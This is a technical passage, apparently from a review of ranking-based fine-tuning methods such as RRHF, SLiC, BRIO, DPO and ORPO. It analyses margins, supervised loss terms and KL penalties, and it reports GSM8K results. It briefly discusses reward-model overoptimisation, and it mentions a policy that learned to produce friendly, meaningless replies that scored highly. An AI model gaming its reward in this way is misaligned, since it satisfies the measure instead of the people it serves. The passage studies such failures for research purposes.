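The published settings look much more similar once they are in the same units. The table converts each one to a gap in average log-probability between two responses of equal length. The results are approximate because they use rounded average lengths for each dataset and count each word as one token.

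| Method and data | Score | Margin | Length | Equivalent on averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, Reddit posts | Total | 1.0 | 25 | 0.04 |
| SLiC, CNN/DailyMail | Total | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| SLiC, writing questions (SQuAD) | Total | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| BRIO, CNN/DailyMail | Total ÷ length² | 0.001 per rank | 50 | 0.05 per rank |
| BRIO, New York Times | Total ÷ length² | 0.001 per rank | 120 | 0.12 per rank |
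| BRIO, XSum (BBC news) | Total ÷ length^0.6 | 0.1 per rank | 23 | 0.03 per rank |

Liu and colleagues searched for BRIO's margin between 0.00001 and 1, and the values they chose for CNN/DailyMail and XSum differ by a factor of 100. However, they also divided the log-probabilities by a different power of the length for each dataset. When converted to the same scale, the two margins differ by less than a factor of two.

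In SLiC's final experiments, Zhao and colleagues kept the margin at 10 for eight tasks and tuned only the learning rate. Averaged over tokens, that margin is five times larger for short questions than for news summaries. The trained models still improved on their supervised starting points in all eight tasks, so the method seems to tolerate a fairly wide range of margins, at least when the loss uses total log-probabilities.

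### SLiC's comparison of four losses

Zhao and colleagues compared a constant margin, a quality-based margin, BRIO's rank-based margin and a loss with no margin at all. The last of these, the expected reward loss, works without comparing pairs. It treats the candidates' probabilities as shares of a whole and maximises the average quality under those shares:

$$-\sum_i q_i \, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}.$$

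Training with this loss can stall when the candidates' lengths vary. In the running example, D's total of −20 gives it almost all of the share. The average reward is therefore almost exactly D's reward of −1.0, and small changes in the other three probabilities barely affect it. Candidates from the same beam search, as in SLiC's comparison, usually have more similar totals.

All four versions started from the same summarisation model with 500 million parameters and included a cross-entropy term. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each loss, and the margin size for losses that had a margin. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for four summarisation datasets. The last column gives the relative improvement over the starting model in a score that combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

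| Loss | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Reddit stories | SAMSum | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| Constant margin | 46.73 | 48.11 | 30.34 | 55.19 | 4.27 |
| Quality-based margin | 46.11 | 47.62 | 30.84 | 54.58 | 3.63 |
| Rank-based margin | 46.62 | 47.93 | 30.87 | 54.56 | 3.49 |
| Expected reward | 46.49 | 47.77 | 30.99 | 54.42 | 3.47 |

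The constant margin performed best overall, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact size of the differences between them. This gives some support to RRHF's use of only the order of the rewards, but not to dropping the margin, since the best loss had one and the comparison did not include a hinge loss with zero margin.

Even the ranking of the four is uncertain. On the Reddit stories, the order is almost reversed, with the constant margin last. Elsewhere in the same experiments, three runs of the expected reward loss with the same listed settings improved the combined score by 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96%. These runs came from different groups of tests, and the settings shared within each group varied between groups. Their spread of 0.76 points is nearly as large as the 0.80-point gap between the best and worst loss in the table.

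The rank-based version differed from the constant and quality-based versions in its choice of pairs as well as its margin. It used all pairs in the list, whereas the other two sampled pairs at random and so had the practical advantage of needing less memory.

### Evidence on leaving the margin out

Yuan and colleagues said they left BRIO's margin out of RRHF because results were good without it and tuning it took a lot of time. They gave no figures with this explanation, so a margin might still have helped. RRHF's supervised term may partly replace the margin, because it keeps raising A's probability even when A is already ahead.

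Tuning the margin can take a lot of compute, because each value requires a training run and BRIO's search range covered five orders of magnitude. But much of that range exists because of BRIO's unusual length penalties, and a loss on plain averages needs a much narrower search.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*. They trained T5-base (220 million parameters) to translate sentences into formal logic, so that an automatic theorem prover could derive a conclusion from its premises whenever a human reader would accept it. The model wrote several translations of each sentence, and the researchers ranked them by how many successful proofs each one was used in. They then trained on BRIO's loss with length-normalised scores and tried margins of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 per rank, each with three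 weights on the rank term. The best combination had a margin of 0.01.

The researchers tried a margin of zero, which did worse than the one they chose, but perhaps only slightly. They chose after one round of training on a dataset with 276 validation and 408 test problems. Five full rounds raised the success rate on that dataset only from 5.6% to 7.4%, a gain of about seven test problems, so the difference between two margins after one round could easily be luck.

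For logistic losses, Meng and colleagues varied SimPO's margin, $\gamma$. Raising it from zero at first improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but raising it further lowered the win rate. Ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the trained model orders correctly, kept rising even as the win rate fell, so it is a poor guide to the best margin. Larger margins also lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Setting $\gamma$ to zero did much less harm than removing length normalisation.

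These results only partly apply to RRHF. SimPO has no supervised term to protect the preferred response, so a large margin is probably riskier in SimPO than in RRHF. SimPO's logistic loss also separates the scores even without a margin, so adding a margin may help more with a hinge loss such as RRHF's.

### Margins that adapt to each pair

*BRIDO* is the most recent test of a quality-based margin against BRIO's rank-based one. To reduce invented content in summaries, it ranked candidates mainly by their similarity to each other, on the theory that invented details differ from one candidate to the next. Lee and colleagues searched over the type and size of the margin, the number of candidates and the weight of the rank term. The best combination on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail used the quality-based margin.

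The winning margin on XSum was 0.01 times the difference in similarity, which the code measures on a scale from 0 to 1, so no pair could have a margin above 0.01. BRIO's own XSum margin rose from 0.1 for neighbours to 1.5 for the best and worst of sixteen candidates. The winning margin may therefore have won as much because it was small as because it was based on quality.

One version of *BRIDO* ranked candidates by similarity to the reference summary, as BRIO does, but kept the quality-based margin. GPT-4 rated how faithful the summaries were to the article from 1 to 5. This version scored 3.77 on XSum and 4.52 on CNN/DailyMail, while BRIO scored 3.68 and 4.45. BRIO had higher ROUGE scores on both datasets. The two models also differed in the number of candidates and the weight of the rank term, so the margin may not have caused either difference.

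DPO has no margin setting, but its loss subtracts the reference model's gap in total log-probability from the policy's gap, so the reference model's gap also acts as an adaptive margin. For A and D, this margin is −60 − (−20) = −40. Because the margin is negative, the loss in the earlier DPO example fell while A was still far less probable than D. RainbowPO reduces this problem by mixing the reference model's gap with a fixed positive margin.

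### Noisy rankings

Label noise affects a hinge loss in two opposite ways. Suppose a ranker is right 73% of the time, roughly the accuracy of SLiC-HF's ranking model, and the policy learns a general rule that gives all similar pairs the same gap $g$ in favour of the truly better response. The average penalty is

$$0.73\,\max(0,\; m - g) + 0.27\,\max(0,\; m + g).$$

Without a margin, any positive gap $g$ gives an average loss of $0.27g$ because of the wrong labels, and a tie gives zero loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy scores good and bad responses equally, even though nearly three quarters of the labels are right. With a positive margin $m$, a tie gives a loss of $m$, and a gap of $g = m$ gives only $0.54m$. The loss is now lowest when the gap equals the margin in the direction that most of the labels support, so in this respect a margin makes the hinge more robust to noise.

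The gap would be the same whether the labels were 51% or 99% accurate, though. With a logistic loss that has no margin, the best gap depends on label accuracy, because it equals the logarithm of the odds that a label is correct, divided by $\beta$. At 73% accuracy and $\beta = 10$, that is 0.10, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy falls towards 50%.

A constant margin makes ranking errors more harmful if the policy memorises individual labels, which can happen when a large model trains on the same data several times. Suppose the ranker wrongly places C above B. Without a margin, the loss pushes the two together and stops at a tie. With a constant margin of 0.2, it continues until C leads by 0.2. A quality-based margin limits this damage. The rewards of B and C differ by only 0.5, so at 0.1 per point of reward, C needs a lead of just 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a ranker is most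 likely to be wrong when the rewards are close, which is also when this margin is smallest.

A rank-based margin gives weaker protection. It sets the same margin for B–C as for C–D, although the reward gap for C–D is three times as large. It would also separate two responses with identical rewards, in whatever order the sort left them, unless the code skips ties.

A quality-based margin depends on the scale of the rewards. If D's reward were −100, as in the earlier example, the margin for A–D would be 10.2, and no sensible policy could satisfy it. Rescaling each list's rewards to run from 0 to 1, or capping the margin, avoids this. Neither corrects a reward model that overrates a certain style, so the largest margins may still go to the pairs whose reward gaps this error inflates most.

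### Choosing a starting value

For a hinge loss on average log-probabilities, margins of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 per rank are sensible first values to try. This range includes RRHF's choice and most of the converted values from BRIO and SLiC-HF. Longer lists need a smaller margin per rank. For example, keeping the best response 0.3 ahead of the worst requires 0.1 per rank with four candidates but 0.02 with sixteen.

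Margins are most likely to help when the ranking is reliable, the candidates differ clearly in quality and many pairs end up with nearly equal scores during training. When the rankings are often uncertain, a quality-based margin on rescaled rewards is safer. A margin of zero is reasonable if the loss already has a strong supervised term.

Before training, it is useful to count how many pairs a margin would make active, given the starting policy's score gaps. In the example, three of the six pairs are active without a margin, four with a margin of 0.1 per rank, and all six with a constant margin of 1.0. The hinge's main advantage is that it leaves well-ordered pairs alone, and a margin that activates nearly every pair removes that advantage. If most pairs are still active late in training, the margin is probably larger than the policy can reach by improving its ranking, and the next run should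 use a smaller one.

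## Adding the supervised term

A margin sets how far apart two scores must be but doesn't constrain their overall level. If all four scores in the example fell by 5, the rank term would still be 1.0, but the probability of a typical token in A would drop from 0.30 to 0.002.

This freedom matters because the candidates hold almost none of the policy's probability. Even D, the most likely candidate, has a total log-probability of −20, which is a probability of about two in a billion. Nearly all the rest belongs to responses outside the list, which the rank term affects only through the weights they share with the candidates. Training can therefore put the candidates in order while moving probability to unranked text. The resulting fall in the probability of good responses is called likelihood displacement. The supervised term counters this by directly raising the probability of one response,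 A. Because the probabilities at each step must add up to one, making A's next token more likely takes probability from the alternatives, including tokens that no candidate contains.

The supervised term can also prevent some ties, as a margin does. Suppose its push on A's score is +1, and the rank term's pushes on A, B, C and D are +2, −1, +1 and −2. With the same steps of 0.1 as before, the four scores move first to −0.9, −1.0, −1.4 and −1.2, and then to −0.8, −1.0, −1.3 and −1.3. The rank term is now zero. A ended in a tie with B without the supervised term, but here it leads and keeps rising. C and D are still tied because the supervised term separates only its target from the rest.

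### What to imitate

RRHF and PRO both add a supervised term that trains the model to imitate the highest-ranked candidate. Yuan and colleagues point out that this makes ordinary supervised fine-tuning a special case of RRHF, because with a single response per prompt there are no pairs to rank and only the supervised term remains. Song and colleagues use the term in PRO to keep the text fluent while the ranking term optimizes for the reward model's preferences.

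The supervised term in SLiC-HF can use either the human-written reference summary or the best of eight samples from the policy as its target. Zhao and colleagues tried both with each of their two rankers. The figures are the percentage of the trained policy's summaries that their ranking model preferred to the human reference.

| Ranker of the candidates | Target: human reference | Target: best candidate |
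|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 86.21 | 85.51 |
| Reward model | 82.42 | 83.52 |

The reference does better in one row and the best candidate in the other. The validation set has about 6,000 posts, so each figure has a standard error of roughly half a point, and neither difference means much. The summaries were also almost the same length. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method works where no human reference exists, and they used the best-candidate version in a human evaluation of their own models.

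Fine-tuning on the best candidates without any rank term also improved the summariser, which might suggest that they would be the better target. However, Zhao and colleagues found that this gain did not add to the gain from SLiC-HF. Perhaps the policy had already learned from the ranked pairs most of what it could learn from the best candidates.

The two targets can differ far more in quality than they did on Reddit posts. In the Helpful and Harmless data, the responses that human judges preferred have an average reward of −1.24, slightly below the −1.18 of Alpaca's own output. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on those responses, its reward fell to −1.46. The best candidates for Alpaca averaged −0.95, so switching from the best candidate to the dataset's response would have given RRHF a clearly worse target by this measure. Human judges also compared RRHF's output with the dataset's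 preferred responses and chose RRHF's 59 times out of 100, with 30 ties and 11 losses.

Machine translation has a similar problem with its references. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that quality metrics often rated translations by strong models above the human ones in standard datasets. Their method, CPO, therefore imitates whichever translation ranks highest and contrasts it with the lowest:

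$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The first part is DPO's loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability, so the reference log-probabilities cancel. Without the original reference model, this part no longer keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Xu and colleagues added the second part to keep it close to the distribution of preferred responses instead.

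ORPO, by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), also imitates the preferred response of each pair, but goes further and does without a separate SFT stage. Its supervised term has to teach a pretrained model to answer instructions at all, while a smaller second term steers it away from the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda_{\text{OR}} \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}.$$

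Here $P(y)$ is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, the typical token probability from the first table. It is 0.30 for A (odds 0.43) and 0.37 for D (odds 0.58). The second term is therefore 0.85 before weighting, while the supervised loss, averaged over tokens, is 1.2. Because $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ multiplies the preference term, a small value makes the supervised term relatively strong. Hong and colleagues set it to 0.1 for Mistral-7B.

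Human references are the obvious target for the supervised term if they are better than every candidate. Adding them to the candidate list and imitating the top-ranked response has the same effect wherever the ranker puts them first. If the candidates are better, imitating a reference pulls the policy toward a worse response. But the choice of top candidate, unlike a reference, depends on the ranker. If the ranker overrates a response enough to put it first, that response wins every pair and is also the text the policy learns to copy.

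### Summed or averaged

In RRHF's printed formula, the supervised loss is a sum over the tokens of the best response, whereas the scores in the rank term are averages:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{A,t} \mid x, y_{A,<t}), \qquad L = L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{ft}}.$$

For the example, this gives a loss of 60 + 1.0 = 61. The gradients are a better guide to the balance between the terms than the totals. With respect to the log-probability of any one token of A, the gradient has magnitude 1 for the supervised term and 0.04 for the rank term, so the supervised term is 25 times as strong. Averaging the supervised loss over the 50 tokens instead reduces its value to 1.2 and its gradient magnitude per token to 0.02, half that of the rank term.

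Under the printed formula, RRHF on this prompt is close to plain SFT on A with a small correction for the ranking. The imbalance grows with length. If A had 200 tokens and the same average log-probability, the supervised push on each token would still be 1, but the rank term's push would shrink to 0.01. Averaging the supervised term over A's tokens keeps the ratio of the supervised push to the rank push at one to two, however long A is.

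The released RRHF code may not match the formula. Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF adds only about 30 lines to the SFT training script of Stanford's Alpaca project, which uses the standard loss of the Transformers library. That loss averages over tokens, so the RRHF code probably does too, although a custom loss might not. Anyone reusing the code can check the line that reduces the token losses to one number.

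That line can also cause an error because code often stores the log-probabilities of a batch in one array, with zeros for the prompt and the padding. A plain mean then divides by the full width of the array, so the strength of the supervised term depends on the length of the prompt. With a prompt of 100 tokens and responses padded to C's length of 60, the divisor is 160 and the supervised push on each token of A drops to 0.006.

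### The rank weights that RRHF tried

RRHF adds its two losses without weights. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the rank term by 10 and by 100, following BRIO, but got worse results in preliminary experiments. They give no figures for these experiments.

The interpretation of this trial also depends on whether the code sums or averages the supervised loss. If it sums the loss, a rank weight of 10 gives each token of A a rank push of 0.4 and a supervised push of 1. The supervised term would still dominate, so poor results at that weight would suggest that RRHF works best with very little ranking. If the code averages the loss, weights of 10 and 100 make the rank term 20 and 200 times as strong as the supervised term, and poor results are unsurprising. The second reading is more plausible, and it means that the trial doesn't show whether a weight of 0.5 or 3 would beat 1.

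BRIO's weights were unlikely to transfer to RRHF because the two methods normalize for length differently. For CNN/DailyMail, BRIO's score divides the sum of the token log-probabilities by the square of the summary's length. In a 50-token summary, each token's log-probability is therefore multiplied by 1/2,500, compared with 1/50 in RRHF's plain average. At that length, a weight of 100 on BRIO's score has the same effect per token as a weight of 2 on RRHF's.

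The balance is simpler for losses on total log-probabilities, such as SLiC-HF's. Each violated pair pushes up every token of the better response with weight 1, and a summed supervised term pushes up every token of its target with weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the supervised term therefore pushes each token exactly as hard as one violated pair does.

### Weights in later methods

PRO weights the supervised term by $0.05(l-1)^2$, which is 0.45 for the example's four candidates. The square may be there because the number of pairs in a ranking also grows roughly with the square of its length. But PRO's loss is not a sum over pairs, and without the temperatures, the gradient that raises the best response's score stays below 1 however long the ranking is. The supervised term therefore gains influence relative to the ranking loss as rankings get longer.

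From 2024, developers also began adding a supervised term to DPO. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems, giving DPO and a token-averaged supervised loss equal weight. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same kind of term with a weight of 0.2. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) for models that handle images and text. MPO weights DPO at 0.8, a loss that rates each response separately at 0.2, and the supervised term at 1. InternVL3, a 2025 image-and-text model, was also trained with MPO.

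Training libraries now offer the mixture as a setting. Swift, an open library for fine-tuning, adds the supervised term to DPO to keep training stable, with a default weight of 1, according to its documentation. The developers also recommend SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, so the policy trains on them in both stages. Swift's *人类偏好对齐训练文档*, a Chinese-language guide to an older version, lists the same default, but its sample command for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model sets the weight to 0.1. A later edition of the Swift documentation adds an option to weight several losses separately, with MPO as the example.

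These numbers are hard to compare directly because each multiplies a different loss. The next table converts them to pushes on a single token of A at the start of training. RRHF and PRO use all four candidates, and the other methods use only A and D, with $\beta = 0.1$ for CPO and DPO.

| Method | Supervised weight | Preference push | Supervised push, averaged | Supervised push, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
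| RRHF | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| PRO | 0.45 | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| CPO | 1 | 0.098 | 0.02 | 1 |
| ORPO (preference weight 0.1) | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

With a weight of 1, the supervised term can therefore be weaker than the preference term or 20 times stronger. ORPO is an exception because its supervised term is about 12 times as strong as its preference term even when averaged, which fits a method that has to replace SFT.

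In DPO and CPO, unlike in RRHF, averaging the supervised loss over tokens makes its strength relative to the preference loss depend on response length. DPO and CPO score a response by summing its token log-probabilities, so the preference gradient on each token's log-probability isn't divided by length, but the averaged supervised gradient is. For a preferred response of 500 tokens, a supervised weight of 1 gives a gradient of 0.002 per token, compared with DPO's initial 0.05. A weight tuned on short dialogues may therefore have little effect on long solutions.

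The balance also shifts during training, because the preference push fades or stops as the pairs separate, while the supervised push stays constant. In the example, the rank term had no effect after two steps, and only imitation of A was still changing the policy. Yuan and colleagues trained for three passes over the data without early stopping, so many prompts probably spent part of that time in this state. A supervised weight that seems modest in the first hundred steps can therefore dominate the last thousand.

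If the preference loss uses average log-probabilities, a weight of 1 on an averaged supervised term is a reasonable starting point, because the two terms then produce gradients of similar size. Logging the two gradients separately for a few hundred steps is a useful check before trusting any published weight.

### Cross-entropy or a KL penalty

Cross-entropy is one of two ways to keep the policy close to its starting model. In the original SLiC experiments, Zhao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which compares the policy's token probabilities with those of the frozen starting model at each position of the reference text. Both versions improved the combined ROUGE score by almost the same amount, 4.06% with cross-entropy and 4.09% with KL.

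The near-tie between KL and cross-entropy regularisation may be partly due to a reporting error. On the Reddit stories, the KL version's three ROUGE scores match those of a run with no regularisation to two decimal places, which suggests that they were copied by mistake. On the other three datasets, cross-entropy has the higher ROUGE-1 on XSum (48.11 against 47.96) and SAMSum (55.19 against 54.87), and KL has the higher score on CNN/DailyMail (46.80 against 46.73). None of these gaps is large enough to show that either is better, so the conclusion that they perform similarly still holds.

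The KL penalty and cross-entropy still work differently. At the start of training the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so the KL penalty is zero and has no effect. After that, it resists any movement away from the copy, upward or downward. Cross-entropy pushes the target's probability up throughout training. In SLiC the reference text was not one of the ranked candidates, so the difference hardly mattered. If the target were A, as in RRHF, a KL penalty would work against the rank term, which needs A's probability to rise.

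SLiC's KL penalty is also narrower than PPO's. SLiC applies it only along the reference text, while PPO applies it to text the policy has just generated and so penalizes drift there. Cross-entropy is likewise limited to the reference text, so neither it nor SLiC's KL penalty fully replaces a penalty on fresh samples.

Zhao and colleagues recommended KL for SLiC but later chose cross-entropy for SLiC-HF, partly because it needs no second copy of the model. In the final SLiC runs, they set the KL weight so that its product with the learning rate was always 0.00001. At the best learning rates, the weight was 1 on five of the eight tasks, about 3 on one and 10 on the other two. With plain gradient descent, this rule keeps the size of the regulariser's step constant, so the learning rate scales only the rank term.

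Yuan and colleagues gave a different reason for leaving the KL penalty out of RRHF. PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing, whereas RRHF samples once, before training, so in their view the penalty serves no purpose. That argument addresses the quality of the training samples, but the policy itself can drift even when the data are fixed, and in RRHF only the supervised term restrains that drift.

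### The supervised term as a guard against overoptimisation

The supervised term has a theoretical justification as well as a practical one. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a theory of overoptimisation, which occurs when a policy earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward model. Those errors are most likely for responses unlike any in the training data.

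Suppose some response E appears in none of the comparisons. A reward model that gives E a reward of 3 and one that gives it −3 may fit the human choices among A, B, C and D equally well. A policy trained on the first will move towards E for no good reason. Liu and colleagues therefore train the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}.$$

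$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The inner minimisation acts as an adversary, looking for a reward function that makes the policy look bad relative to a baseline $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A false reward raises the loss on responses covered by many comparisons, which limits how far the adversary can change their rewards. It can freely lower the reward of responses that no comparison covers, so the policy gains nothing by producing them. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could subtract a huge constant from every reward and leave $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ unchanged. The constant $\eta$ sets the weight of the policy's reward relative to the fit to the comparisons.

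Solving this directly would mean training two models against each other. The derivation avoids that in three steps.

1. Under certain conditions on the set of possible reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be exchanged without changing the solution. The inner problem is then to find the best policy for a given reward.
2. That problem has the solution DPO started from, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The best achievable value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.
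3. Written in terms of this policy, the reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$ and leaves only the baseline's average of $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

The reference model's part of that average does not depend on the policy being trained, so it drops out as well. What remains is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

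If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the second part is the SFT loss on those responses, with weight $\eta\beta$. The supervised term is all that remains of the adversary in the algorithm. Liu and colleagues proved that the performance gap between the resulting policy and any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons.

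The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward function is among those considered and that training finds the exact minimum. It also requires the data to cover the responses of the policy one hopes to match. The exchange in the first step usually relies on a form of convexity, which the set of rewards a neural network can represent may not have. These assumptions are common in such proofs, but they mean that the result explains why the term can help without guaranteeing that it will in a particular training run.

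Its guidance on the weight is also limited. In the theory, $\eta$ should shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve the weight. None of the published recipes above adjusts the weight this way. The theory also uses the total log-probability of the response, whereas most software averages it over tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, a supervised term with a weight of 1 corresponds to $\eta = 10$ if summed and $\eta = 0.2$ if averaged over 50 tokens.

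A more basic gap is that the proof does not apply to RRHF, because the cancellation in the third step depends on DPO's score, the log-ratio to a reference model. RRHF has no reference model, compares average log-probabilities per token and uses a hinge, so its loss does not correspond to a reward function in the same way. The intuition still applies, since imitating a known good response takes probability away from unseen ones.

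The argument also doesn't cover errors in the rankings. The adversary must satisfy the comparisons, and if the ranker consistently overrates a certain style, the comparisons contain that error. The online variant of RRHF that collapsed into friendly, meaningless replies also had a supervised term, but it trained the model to copy the highest-scoring candidate, which by then was often one of those replies. Human-written targets don't come from the reward model's mistakes, which is a reason to prefer them when the ranker is weak and decent references exist.

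## Recognising and repairing damage to the model

A policy can learn to rank responses far more accurately while its own answers get much worse. Ranking accuracy depends only on the gaps between the scores of existing texts. When the policy generates an answer, the result depends on which tokens in the whole vocabulary are most probable at each step, and a ranking loss controls those probabilities only indirectly. Adding a supervised term helps but doesn't always prevent the damage.

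### Better ranking and worse answers

The clearest example comes from mathematics. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four LLaMA models on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with written solutions. Each model then wrote three correct and three incorrect solutions to every training question. The correct solution had the higher average log-probability in 68% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The models that ranked solutions better also solved more test problems, with a correlation of 0.93 across the four. Wang and colleagues therefore hoped that training a model to rank solutions would help it solve problems.

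To test this with full rankings, they built a dataset called GSM8K-RANK from 1,000 training questions with eight candidate solutions each. ChatGPT compared each candidate with the reference solution and rated it from 1 to 10, taking off a point for every wrong step. Each candidate's rank was based on the average of three ratings.

The table gives results for LLaMA-7B. The first column is the share of 919 test problems solved, averaged over three training runs. The other two columns use newly sampled solutions to the training questions. Perplexity here measures how poorly the trained model predicts correct solutions, so lower is better.

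| Training loss | Problems solved (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) | Perplexity of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 20.82 | 68.72 | 1.60 |
| With RRHF's rank term | 7.51 | 87.44 | 1.80 |
| With PRO's ranking loss | 18.73 | 86.58 | 2.34 |
| With a logistic-style loss over all pairs | 7.03 | 88.89 | 7.81 |

For LLaMA-7B, RRHF's rank term raised ranking accuracy by almost 19 points but cut the share of problems solved by nearly two thirds. Better ranking no longer went with better problem-solving once the model was trained directly on ranking. The other three models also solved fewer problems with either RRHF's or PRO's loss than with plain fine-tuning. Averaged over all four models, plain fine-tuning solved 24.83% of the problems, PRO 21.00% and RRHF 10.00%.

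In one test question, a girl has 192 crayons, melts them eight at a time into muffins and sells each muffin for $1.50. The correct total is $36. The fine-tuned model answered $300 because it added 8 to 192 instead of dividing. The model trained with the logistic-style loss produced a long, repetitive string of divisions and never reached an answer.

The small rise in perplexity, from 1.60 to 1.80, makes a 100-token solution about 130,000 times less probable. However, perplexity is a poor measure of how much damage training has done. PRO had a higher perplexity than RRHF but solved more than twice as many problems.

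Wang and colleagues also tried smaller weights on RRHF's rank term. The model solved 7.51% of problems at a weight of 1, 11.79% at 0.5, 15.05% at 0.3 and 18.75% at 0.1. Even at 0.1, it solved about 19 fewer problems than a model trained with plain fine-tuning. Chance could explain part of that gap, but it doesn't easily explain the steady improvement as the weight fell. RRHF's developers had chosen a weight of 1 over 10 and 100 for dialogue, but 1 was far too high for this task.

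### Decent answers pushed down

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss pushing down the probability of the worse candidates. These came from a capable model, so most were fluent and many of their steps were right. A solution with one slip in its last line shares most of its text with a correct solution, so lowering its probability also makes the shared steps less likely. RRHF applies the same push to every violated pair, whether the worse solution contains one slip or makes no sense.

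In a list of eight candidates, the loss can push down all but the best, because each of the other seven ranks below at least one candidate. In the running example, it pushes down B, the second-best response, for the same reason.

An ablation of the logistic-style loss supports this diagnosis. The unprotected version solved 7.03% of problems. Removing the downward push on only the lowest-rated candidates raised this to 12.57%, and removing it on all worse candidates raised it to 25.68%. Much of the harm therefore came from pushing down middle-ranked candidates.

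PRO suffered less damage, apparently because of its temperatures. Without them, it solved only 7.18%. Wang and colleagues think the temperatures give the worse candidates a more reasonable penalty. The temperatures also push the best candidate up more strongly, which could be another explanation for the result.

### Two ways to protect the worse candidates

The simpler remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the worse candidate's score as a constant when the software computes the update. Applied to RRHF, with $\text{sg}$ marking the constant, it gives

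$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max\big(0,\; \text{sg}(p_i) - p_j\big).$$

The value of the loss stays the same, but training can now reduce it only by raising the better candidate. In the running example, the pushes on A, B, C and D change from +2, −1, +1 and −2 to +2, 0, +1 and 0. With steps of 0.1 as before, A and B end at −0.9, and C and D at −1.0. No candidate has become less probable. C has risen from −1.5 to match D, but D is still as probable as it was at the start, which would be a poor result if D were a harmful response.

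With this change, RRHF solved 25.53% of problems instead of 7.51%, and PRO solved 25.82% instead of 18.73%. RRHF's perplexity on correct solutions fell to 1.35, lower than after plain fine-tuning. Its ranking accuracy also fell, from 87.44% to 79.89%, even though it solved more than three times as many problems.

The other remedy still pushes worse candidates down, but only to a certain point. Wang and colleagues added a second exponential to their logistic-style loss:

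$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big\{1 + \sum_{i \succ j}\Big[e^{s_j - s_i} + e^{2s_j^{*} - 2\beta - s_i - s_j}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $s_j^{*}$ is the lowest score among the candidates that rank above $j$. The first exponential raises $s_i$ and lowers $s_j$. The second grows as $s_j$ falls, and raises it again. The two effects on $s_j$ cancel at $s_j = s_j^{*} - \beta$, which acts as a soft lower bound. Unlike a margin, $\beta$ limits how large the gap can grow before training starts to narrow it.

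For D in the running example, the lowest score among the better candidates is C's −1.5. With $\beta = 0.15$, the bound is −1.65. D's score is −1.0, so the loss pushes it down, but if D fell to −2.0, the loss would push it back up. However, the bound is relative, so if all four scores fell by 5, it would fall by 5 too, and the value of the loss would not change.

LLaMA-7B solved 26.08% of problems with this loss, the best result. But the method needs a well-chosen $\beta$, because a value that is too small hardly separates good and bad solutions, and one that is too large removes the protection. Wang and colleagues chose 0.05 for LLaMA-7B and 0.15 for the other three models after a search on 400 validation problems.

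### How much the ranking adds

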